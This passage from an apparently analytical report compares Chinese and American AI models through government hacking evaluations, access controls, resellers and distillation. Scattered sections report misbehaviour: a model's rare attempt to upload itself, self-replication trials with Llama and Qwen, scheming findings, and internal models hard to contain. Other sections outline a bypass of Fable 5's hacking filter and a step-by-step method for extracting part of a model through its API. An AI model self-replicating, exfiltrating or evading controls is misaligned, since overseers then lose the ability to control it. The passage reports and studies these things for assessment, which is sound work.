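CAISI could also check its own set-up. A wrong setting can lower a model's score and make the model look weaker than it is, so CAISI ran V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond and confirmed that it got the score DeepSeek had reported. CAISI also reproduced Z.ai's score for GLM-5.2 on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. This was partly to check the effect of compression, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8-bit precision, as Z.ai itself seems to do for customers, although a 16-bit version was available. These checks rule out gross errors, but both tests ask for short answers, so they don't show that CAISI had the best settings for long tasks with tools, where the Chinese models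 did worst.

CAISI didn't use its access to the weights to retrain the Chinese models, either to bring out hidden abilities or to remove their built-in tendency to refuse requests. Its scores therefore describe the models much as their developers published them.

Even private testing on this scale can miss rare behaviour. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026, finding 5) warned that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The rare upload attempt that Cohere found in an Alibaba model fits that description.

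### British tests of hacking ability

UK AISI privately measured the gap in hacking ability during 2025 and put it at 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September. It first published an estimate in July 2026, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The first test was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the 18 easiest, while the 8 hardest call for more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second test was a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack on it takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million word fragments in each.

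For these results, AISI finds an American model that did about as well as the Chinese one and counts the months between their releases, rather than drawing trend lines.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Similar to Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Simulated network | Similar to Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

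AISI's headline figure of a 4 to 7 month lag fits GLM-5.2 but understates V4 Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the best American ones at hacking, so its lag there must have been longer than seven months. Clark also reads V4 Pro's result on the short tasks less favourably than AISI does, placing it between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

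AISI gives less weight to the network test because it has fewer tests of that kind. When a model gets stuck partway through, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. CAISI's separate analysis of hacking ability also places GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, as the short tasks did.

The British tests cost less to run on Chinese models than on Opus 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt on the network would cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. A tester could therefore give V4 Pro about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

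### Kimi K3, tested before its weights came out

The two governments released their joint results on Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot published the weights. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They tested it on the simulated network from the British tests and on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser.

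| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the highest level | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the American average on ExploitBench and notes that the governments didn't name the models behind it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports GLM-5.2's score of zero. K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best American models on public sale did so in six and seven.

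The governments could say much less about K3 than CAISI had said about GLM-5.2 the week before. They published nothing on its software engineering, science or mathematics. They also estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, which left a wider margin of error than for the other models. The ranking is still fairly reliable, because both tests put K3 above GLM-5.2 and far below the leading American models.

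AISI had said it would run its usual tests on K3 once it had the weights. The two offices updated their joint assessment on 12 August, more than two weeks after the weights appeared, but it still contained only the selected tests. Neither seems to have published a fuller test of K3 by early December. No government seems to have published an assessment of GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max or Kimi K3.1 Pro either, although the weights of all four are available.

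The governments may know more than they have published. AISI did not publish its 2025 measurements until July 2026, and the House chairmen's report has a classified annex. The published official evidence ends in July 2026, and Chinese developers have released several flagship models since then.

### Whether to trust the government figures

A company that disagrees with its PortBench score can't look at the questions. CAISI promised a detailed description in May, but neither DeepSeek nor an independent researcher can check from the published results whether the tasks are fair. CAISI has to accept this limitation to keep the questions out of training data.

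Its public tests provide a partial check. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 39 points on CTF-Archive, whose questions are public, and by 34 on the held-out PortBench, so the large gap doesn't depend on secret questions. But the difference between public and held-out scores doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public questions. V4 Pro's gap to GPT-5.5 grew from 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, to 34 on PortBench, but Opus 4.6's gap also grew, from 2 points to 18. GPT-5.4 mini scored within three points of V4 Pro on both tests. PortBench probably separates the models better because it is harder.

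Another doubt is that the testing office's duties give it a reason to find Chinese models weak. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, declared that they made clear "American AI dominates". The office has since changed its name. Its duties, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

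CAISI's results don't look like propaganda, however. In 2025 it found that an American model could match DeepSeek's best at 35% lower cost, but in 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than other open models. UK AISI reached the same conclusion as CAISI about GLM-5.2's hacking ability on short tasks, although the two offices work together, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

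Anyone with enough hardware can repeat the public tests on the Chinese models. Outsiders would find it harder to repeat the tests on the American models, because they can't get GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 without the usual safeguards, and CAISI's figures for Mythos Preview depend on access that few people had.

A more technical objection is that the tests understate what open models can do. AISI accepts that its set-up probably did so slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from each model. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower in mathematics until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends. A fixed limit on tokens, or word fragments, also disadvantages models that reason at great length.

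But an imperfect set-up lowers American scores too. CAISI measured GPT-5 at 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI had reported 74.9%, and CAISI says its scores on that test tend to be lower than other evaluators'. The measured lag changes only if the set-up lowers one country's scores more than the other's. If better settings had raised V4 Pro's odds of success on every task by half and left the American models unchanged, V4 Pro would have gained about 70 points, which is a little over a month of progress at the rate the American frontier was rising. Doubling its odds would have cut the lag by two months. Correcting a poor set-up could plausibly reduce a lag of eight months to six or seven, but hardly to two.

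### The 3% gap on a public leaderboard

Other measurements make China look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a public ranking of language models. The gap was between 10% and 15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

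A gap in scores can't be converted directly into months, because the size of the gap depends on how hard the test is. In CAISI's own results, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test, 6% behind on GPQA-Diamond and 44% behind on PortBench. On a test where both models score near the top, one can be many months behind but score only a few points lower, as with the easy task that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time and GPT-5.5 solves 99%. Bloomberg's 9% gap and CAISI's eight-month lag, both reported in May 2026, are therefore compatible.

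Bloomberg's series suggests that Chinese models were catching up during 2026, since it uses the same ranking throughout. But the gap may have narrowed partly because scores bunched together near the top, and CAISI has not published a test of V4.1-Flash that would resolve this.

Rankings based on users' votes measure how much people like a model's answers, and a model can match its rival on that while being much worse at attacking software. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking on the day K3 launched. A week later, K3 scored less than half as high as the leading American models on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to attack software.

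Estimates of the gap in months vary too. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, told China Daily that the gap had shrunk from two or three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough to two or three months (Cheng (2026), *China narrowing AI gap with US*). Zhang described this as roughly one generation of models and cited no test. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* attributes its four-month figure to Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and favours open software. CAISI's estimate of six to eight months for overall ability in mid-2026 is the best supported, because CAISI published its method and margins of error and included questions that developers couldn't have trained on. The gap was much smaller in knowledge, science and school mathematics.

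### What a lag can't predict

All of these lags compare Chinese models with earlier American ones. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old American model at short hacking tasks in June 2026, but that doesn't mean China would need four months to match the American models of June. AISI stresses this because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large gains in April, and its results couldn't show whether open models would repeat them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months as Chinese laboratories face export controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

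ExploitBench gives an early indication for hacking. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and Kimi K3, released three months later, scored 32%. In August, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. No government has confirmed that figure, but Z.ai's own score for GLM-5.2 was almost exactly what UK AISI and CAISI found. If the newer score is equally accurate, Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview's April jump on this test in about four months.

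## What China can see of closed American models

CAISI could measure Mythos Preview's hacking ability because Anthropic gave CAISI's testers access to the model. Chinese evaluators have never had an authorised way to use Mythos, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't offer even their ordinary models in mainland China. People there learn about the best American models through user accounts that break the companies' rules, public documents, and the models' answers, which Chinese developers collect as training material.

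### Blocks before Mythos

OpenAI never opened ChatGPT to users in mainland China, but many developers there used its API. In June 2024 the company told them that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, said that eligible Chinese customers could still use the models on servers outside China.

Anthropic has never sold Claude in mainland China, but by 2025 Chinese companies were using it through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) excludes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, for example, became ineligible. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data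 or help the intelligence services, and that they might train competing models on Claude's answers.

### Mythos and the June shutdown

Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but declined to make it generally available (InfoQ, 2026). It gave the model to about 50 partners, mostly American companies, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools (The Manila Times, *Anthropic expands access to powerful Mythos AI model*, 2026). On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in 15 countries (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026). Anthropic would not name the countries. IDM repeats a Financial Times list of 14, which includes India, Japan and much of western Europe but not China.

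A week later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. It put Fable 5, the filtered version, on general sale and released Mythos 5, which lacks the hacking filters, to the existing partners.

On 12 June, a US government order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented.

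The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, people in China could already use a Chinese model to do what the order was meant to prevent.

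The government may have been worried about more than this one bypass. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries would misuse American models.

The order made little formal difference to China, which Anthropic already excluded. But the shutdown also cut off anyone there who was using Fable 5 through a foreign account, after only three days to test it. Organisations in friendly countries lost more, because they had been entitled to use the models.

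The government let some American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 four days later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. A foreign evaluator could therefore see slightly less of the underlying model after its return than in its first three days on sale.

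| From, in 2026 | Who could use Fable | Who could use Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Not yet released | About 50 organisations, mostly American |
| 2 June | Not yet released | About 200 organisations, some of them in 15 other countries |
| 9 June | General public in supported countries | Existing partners, who could move to Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody, for Mythos 5 |
| 26 June | Nobody | A set of American organisations |
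| 1 July | General public in supported countries | A set of American organisations |
| 6 October | General public in supported countries | Vetted organisations and individuals |

### The reaction in Beijing

Two people familiar with the Chinese government's thinking told Reuters in July that officials were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed to develop its own Mythos. At that summer's talks on export limits, officials also discussed making the leak or theft of Chinese AI technology an offence under the national security law.

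By September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had raised this worry in an article that named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI could make it easier to find software flaws and turn them into weapons (ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026)).

These statements don't show that anyone in Beijing had tested Mythos. Anthropic had published the model's results, and officials could have based their fears on those alone. A government that can rely only on published claims has to prepare for them being true. By Z.ai's own measurement, its GLM-5.3 has since come close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, so Chinese officials can now study a model of roughly that strength at home, at least for this one kind of hacking.

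### Who can use Mythos-class models now

Anthropic released new versions of both models on 9 November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, as before. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic had been widening access to Mythos since the summer. On 21 August it made Mythos 5 available in its security product (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). In October it divided its vetting programme for security work into three levels. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

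| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks to test security, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

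Individuals have to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic reviews each application for the top level with the US government. American public bodies have a separate route. Their verified security teams can use Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's cloud servers for government customers, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026).

The programme's rules don't mention nationality, but applicants must also satisfy Anthropic's general rules. Under a version that took effect on 12 November, eligibility depends on both location and ownership (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026)). A Chinese security company is therefore ineligible wherever it operates, but a Chinese citizen who lives in Canada and works for a Canadian company seems to qualify. Some users reported losing their accounts after verifying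 their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

The wider programme also gives a foreign intelligence service more chances to get in under a false identity than it had when about 50 known organisations could use Mythos. Anthropic could observe anyone who did so, because it requires participants to let it retain their data, with limited exceptions. Washington may change the rules again. Chow (2026) reports in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that officials and analysts there were still debating three questions in July, including how tightly to control access to the best American models.

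### Access through resellers

Many people in China use Claude anyway. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) describes brokers who resell usage from Claude accounts to customers there. Typically, the customer sends a prompt to the broker's server, which forwards it to Claude through an account registered abroad and returns the answer.

Two large Chinese companies, Ant Group and ByteDance, reportedly used overseas entities and cloud services to get around Anthropic's restrictions on Claude, and Anthropic responded by looking harder for indirect use (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*). The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Ant's access included Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for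 programmers.

Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. 袁 (2026), in *Claude封号简史* ("A short history of Claude bans"), calculates this as $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion and infers that Chinese users paid a considerable part of it. Anthropic also banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals.

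None of these figures isolates China, and accounts can be banned for many reasons. 袁 describes a Chinese user who expected to be banned for being in China but was banned because Anthropic's system judged the user to be under 18. But even a little access would be enough for testing. At advertised prices, the ten attempts that UK AISI gives each model on its simulated network would cost about $850 with Opus 4.6.

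A tester who buys from a reseller can't be sure which model is answering. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial services that resell access to well-known models and found 17 of them used in 187 academic papers. It audited three in detail. In 45.83% of tests meant to identify a model from its answers, the model did not match the one advertised.

Suppose an American model would score 80% on a test and a cheaper model 50%. If a reseller secretly sends 30% of the questions to the cheaper model, a Chinese analyst would measure 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, which is nine points too low. Fable's own filters add to the uncertainty because they can cause Opus 4.8 to answer in its place. Anthropic tells users whenever this happens, but a reseller doesn't have to pass that notice on.

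The reseller can also record the test questions, and so can Anthropic, which keeps all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days by default. Anthropic says it doesn't train on this data, but a Chinese state laboratory would hardly want to reveal which dangerous abilities it was testing for.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have published tests of closed American models. The largest public effort is by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as Chinese and open-weight models, in seven areas of risk. The laboratory set two thresholds in each area: a "yellow line", beyond which a model needs stronger protections, and a "red line", beyond which the developer should suspend the model's development or use.

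| Area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Hacking | No model crossed the yellow line |
| AI research without human control | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The laboratory could not rule out that most models had crossed it |

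The seventh area was collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line in any area. A February 2026 update tested newer models in five of the areas and added harder hacking scenarios.

Concordia AI, the Beijing safety consultancy, opened a public monitoring platform in November 2025. It began with about 50 models from 15 American, Chinese and European companies and covers risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Its risk index combines what a model can do with how reliably it refuses dangerous requests. In the first results, the highest risk scores had risen over the previous year in all four areas, while scores for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had stayed low.

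A capable model with good safeguards can score as low on this index as a weak one with none, so the index doesn't show how strong American models are. The capability results measure that separately, but they depend on which questions the model would answer through its developer's service.

Some experiments require the files that contain a model's weights. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could make working copies of themselves. In each trial, they ran a model on a machine that held its files, and the model had to copy the files and start the copy. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 in 90%. The researchers could not have run this test on GPT or Claude, because only the developers and their partners have those models' files.

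Chinese companies also compare their new models with American ones at launch. These comparisons are at best a rough guide, since Moonshot and Alibaba reported conflicting scores for Claude Opus 5.5. Analysts in China can check such figures against Western rankings without an account. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models, most of them closed American ones, had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News.

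No Chinese organisation seems to have published a test of any Mythos model. Its intelligence services may have done more in secret.

### What developers and their testers publish

American developers and the organisations they work with publish a good deal about models that China can't use. Anyone in China can read it.

| Document | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards and launch posts | Test results, safeguards, examples of bad behaviour | Size, most of the training method, full test conditions |
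| UK AISI's report of 1 December 2026 | Two OpenAI models' hacking ability without safeguards | A way for outsiders to repeat the test |
| METR's assessment of 5 November 2026 | How fast Anthropic's models are improving | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| Anthropic's securities filing | Revenue, rule-breaking customers, expected speed of AI research | The models' internal results behind that expectation |

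System cards are developers' own reports on a new model's abilities and risks. They and the launch posts are especially useful where filters stop outsiders from testing. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it tested how well the model could predict the effect of genetic changes on the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The test used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models (Anthropic). A Chinese tester with a Fable 5 account could not have found this out by testing, because Fable routed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8.

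Developers choose which results to publish, though, and disclose little about the model itself. Prices are a weak clue to a model's size. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8 at launch, which suggests a larger model. But it cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as similar to Fable 5 or slightly weaker. Five months later, Anthropic charged a fifth less for a better model.

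Outside testers are more independent than the developers. In December UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI disclosed that the network was undefended and that a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. A Chinese official can learn from this that the two models can cheaply take over a complex network, at least under those conditions. But a Chinese laboratory can't repeat the test, because it has no authorised way to get either model without its safeguards.

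METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, drew on internal data that Anthropic let it see. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Chinese developers, presumably among those it had in mind, can read METR's conclusion but cannot learn how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

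The securities filing partly supports METR's account. In an amended version dated 10 November, Anthropic said it had reached a threshold in its safety policy that concerns AI speeding up AI research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. American law penalises companies that mislead investors, so the filing is probably more reliable than a launch post. Outsiders can't assume that a company's safety reports are complete, since METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

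### What the American government can see

CAISI doesn't have to rely on such documents, because the developers cooperate with it. It has tested American models without their public safeguards, so it could tell a weak model from a strong one whose safeguards were blocking its answers.

After the June order, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to any model that significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised that its engineers would work beside the government's testers and that it would set aside computing power for them. Anthropic did not specify whether testers would always get versions without safeguards. Even if they don't, American officials can examine an Anthropic model before it goes on sale, while a Chinese evaluator has to wait for the launch and then find a reseller.

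### Distillation as a way of looking

Chinese developers have also learned about American models by distilling them. A developer that collects a closed model's answers as training data learns what the model does well.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Running a 1,000-question test five times takes 5,000 exchanges, so 16 million would be enough to do this 3,200 times. Anthropic also reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, at least one Chinese company could examine American models through prompts almost as soon as American customers could.

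On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web). In November the House chairmen made distillation the third finding of their report, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models and that American firms help supply the data on which Chinese models train (House Homeland Security Committee). One group of their recommendations would penalize those who extract abilities illicitly.

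Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July. It also quoted two people familiar with Chinese developers who called distillation one of several reasons for China's progress. The officials have a point, since many developers distil their own models, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer, and the technique is not in itself illegal. But the American complaint is mainly about false accounts and broken contracts, which this defence doesn't address.

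In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and had not deliberately added another model's answers. But it acknowledged that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on distillation. DeepSeek's experiments show that the technique can be powerful. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the same base model scored 47.0% after large-scale reward training without those answers. But the smaller model could learn from R1's full reasoning, which closed models such as OpenAI's don't show. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek tried to get around this kind of limit by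 asking Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

GLM-5.3's progress in hacking is harder to explain by distillation. Z.ai had no authorised access to Mythos, and Fable's filters block both hacking requests and requests that look like distillation. Z.ai could have copied from older models such as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic notes had no filter that blocked hacking requests, but copying from a weaker model probably can't account for a score close to Mythos Preview's. Z.ai's explanation, further training in a larger set of simulated workspaces, seems more plausible, although an illicit source remains possible.

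### What answers can and cannot reveal

A large collection of a model's answers shows how good the model is at different kinds of work, how it approaches long tasks and what it refuses to do. Occasionally, answers also reveal part of its design. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues measured the width of several OpenAI models, meaning how many numbers a model uses internally to represent each word fragment.

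1. Before choosing the next fragment, a model computes a score for every fragment in its vocabulary, which may hold tens of thousands.
2. It computes all the scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. If that list has 1,024 numbers, the scores can vary independently in only 1,024 ways.
3. The researchers recovered the scores for many different prompts through OpenAI's API and counted how many independent patterns they contained. The count stopped rising at the model's width.

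"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", a 2024 paper, reported widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two small OpenAI models and recovered the whole final layer of each for under $20. The method did not reveal the rest of the weights. OpenAI then changed its API to make the attack harder.

Answers also can't reveal a model's full training data, its training cost or any ability that a filter blocks. A model trained on the answers is a poor substitute for the original in testing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, a 2023 paper from Berkeley, trained open models to imitate ChatGPT. Human raters at first judged the imitations about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the imitations had picked up its style but had gained little on tasks that the copied answers did not cover. A Chinese laboratory that judged Claude by its own distilled copy would therefore probably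 underestimate Claude.

### Models that stay inside the companies

None of these methods works on unreleased models. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than anything they sold, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be released safely. Some wanted training to stop, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Staff were also debating whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies.

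The report relies on insiders whom outsiders can't question, and it gives no test results showing how much stronger the models are. It is more believable because Anthropic had already disclosed one such model in a risk report and the companies' replies to Axios did not dispute the main point. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

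Six days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He announced that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, in order to work on security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. He gave no date for the next release.

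The pause on releases matters more to Chinese observers than the delay in training. During the pause, the newest general-purpose Anthropic model resellers can offer them is Fable 5.2, from 9 November. They can't tell from its answers how far ahead Anthropic's internal models are.

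## What downloadable weights do not show about China

Chinese developers have unreleased models too, though their many open releases make this easy to forget. Ngor Luong, an analyst at the USCC, wrote in March 2026 that China had gone "all in" on open source and that most of its laboratories publish their models' weights. But foreigners can use those weights to assess only the models that companies chose to publish. They can't download flagships that companies sell only as a service, models that have not left the laboratory, or versions that the Chinese military has adapted for itself. Tests can also miss some of a published model's behavior.

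### ByteDance's closed flagships

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Its research division, Seed, launched Doubao-Seed-2.0 in February 2026. According to TechNode's *ByteDance releases Doubao-Seed-2.0* (2026), ByteDance compared the Pro version with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro and offered it through the Doubao app and its cloud service, Volcano Engine. ByteDance did not publish the model's weights.

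A month later, this ByteDance model was the highest-ranked Chinese model on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. CryptoRank's *ByteDance's Dola-Seed nearly erases Claude's lead* (2026), which draws on Stanford's annual AI Index, lists it under ByteDance's overseas brand as Dola-Seed 2.0, 39 points behind Claude Opus 4.6. A gap of that size means that users would prefer Claude's answer about 56% of the time. In 2025, University of Hong Kong researchers compared 36 models on reasoning in Chinese for *LLM Reasoning* and ranked an older ByteDance model, Doubao 1.5 Pro, first overall, just ahead of GPT-5. Neither ranking tests hacking or long software projects, where government testers found Chinese models weakest, and both predate Kimi K3.

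In the spring of 2026, anyone who judged China by its open models therefore missed the Chinese model that users liked best, which was ByteDance's closed model. None of the six American and British government assessments was of a ByteDance model. Specialists can also overlook the difference between China's open and closed models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes ByteDance among the companies that upgraded their models around the Lunar New Year and states that all of those systems had open weights.

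Outsiders can still test a closed model if the company sells access to it, but ByteDance doesn't always do so. Artificial Analysis could not measure Doubao Seed Code, a programming model from November 2025, because it found no public API (*Doubao Seed Codeの知能、性能、料金の分析*). Open weights don't guarantee a test either. Remler's chart of scores on the hacking test Cybench has no data for Seed 2.0, or for GLM-5 and Qwen3.5, which anyone could have downloaded.

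ByteDance has published some smaller models. Two from 2025 are Seed-OSS and Ouro, an experimental model that runs the same layers repeatedly. Foreign researchers can study ByteDance's ideas in these models but can't infer the strength of its flagship from them.

Remler names seven leading Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. In early December 2026, ByteDance's flagship and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max were closed, and Z.ai had apparently not yet published GLM-5.4's weights. At most four of the seven therefore offered their newest flagship for download.

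The same gap is wider in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no flagship weights at all.

### Models still inside Chinese companies

On 3 December 2026 Zhu Wenjia, a senior member of Seed's management, gave the first systematic public account of the division's technical plans, according to *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026). Zhu said that Seed's next model would be much larger but did not give a size. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) had mentioned early discussions of a model with more than 5 trillion parameters. Zhu also disclosed that Seed had trained its general model to control robots directly and had made progress it had not announced. In another project, still unpublished, Seed had used a general model to design proteins, and an outside laboratory had confirmed the results.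 Foreigners knew of this work only because Zhu mentioned it.

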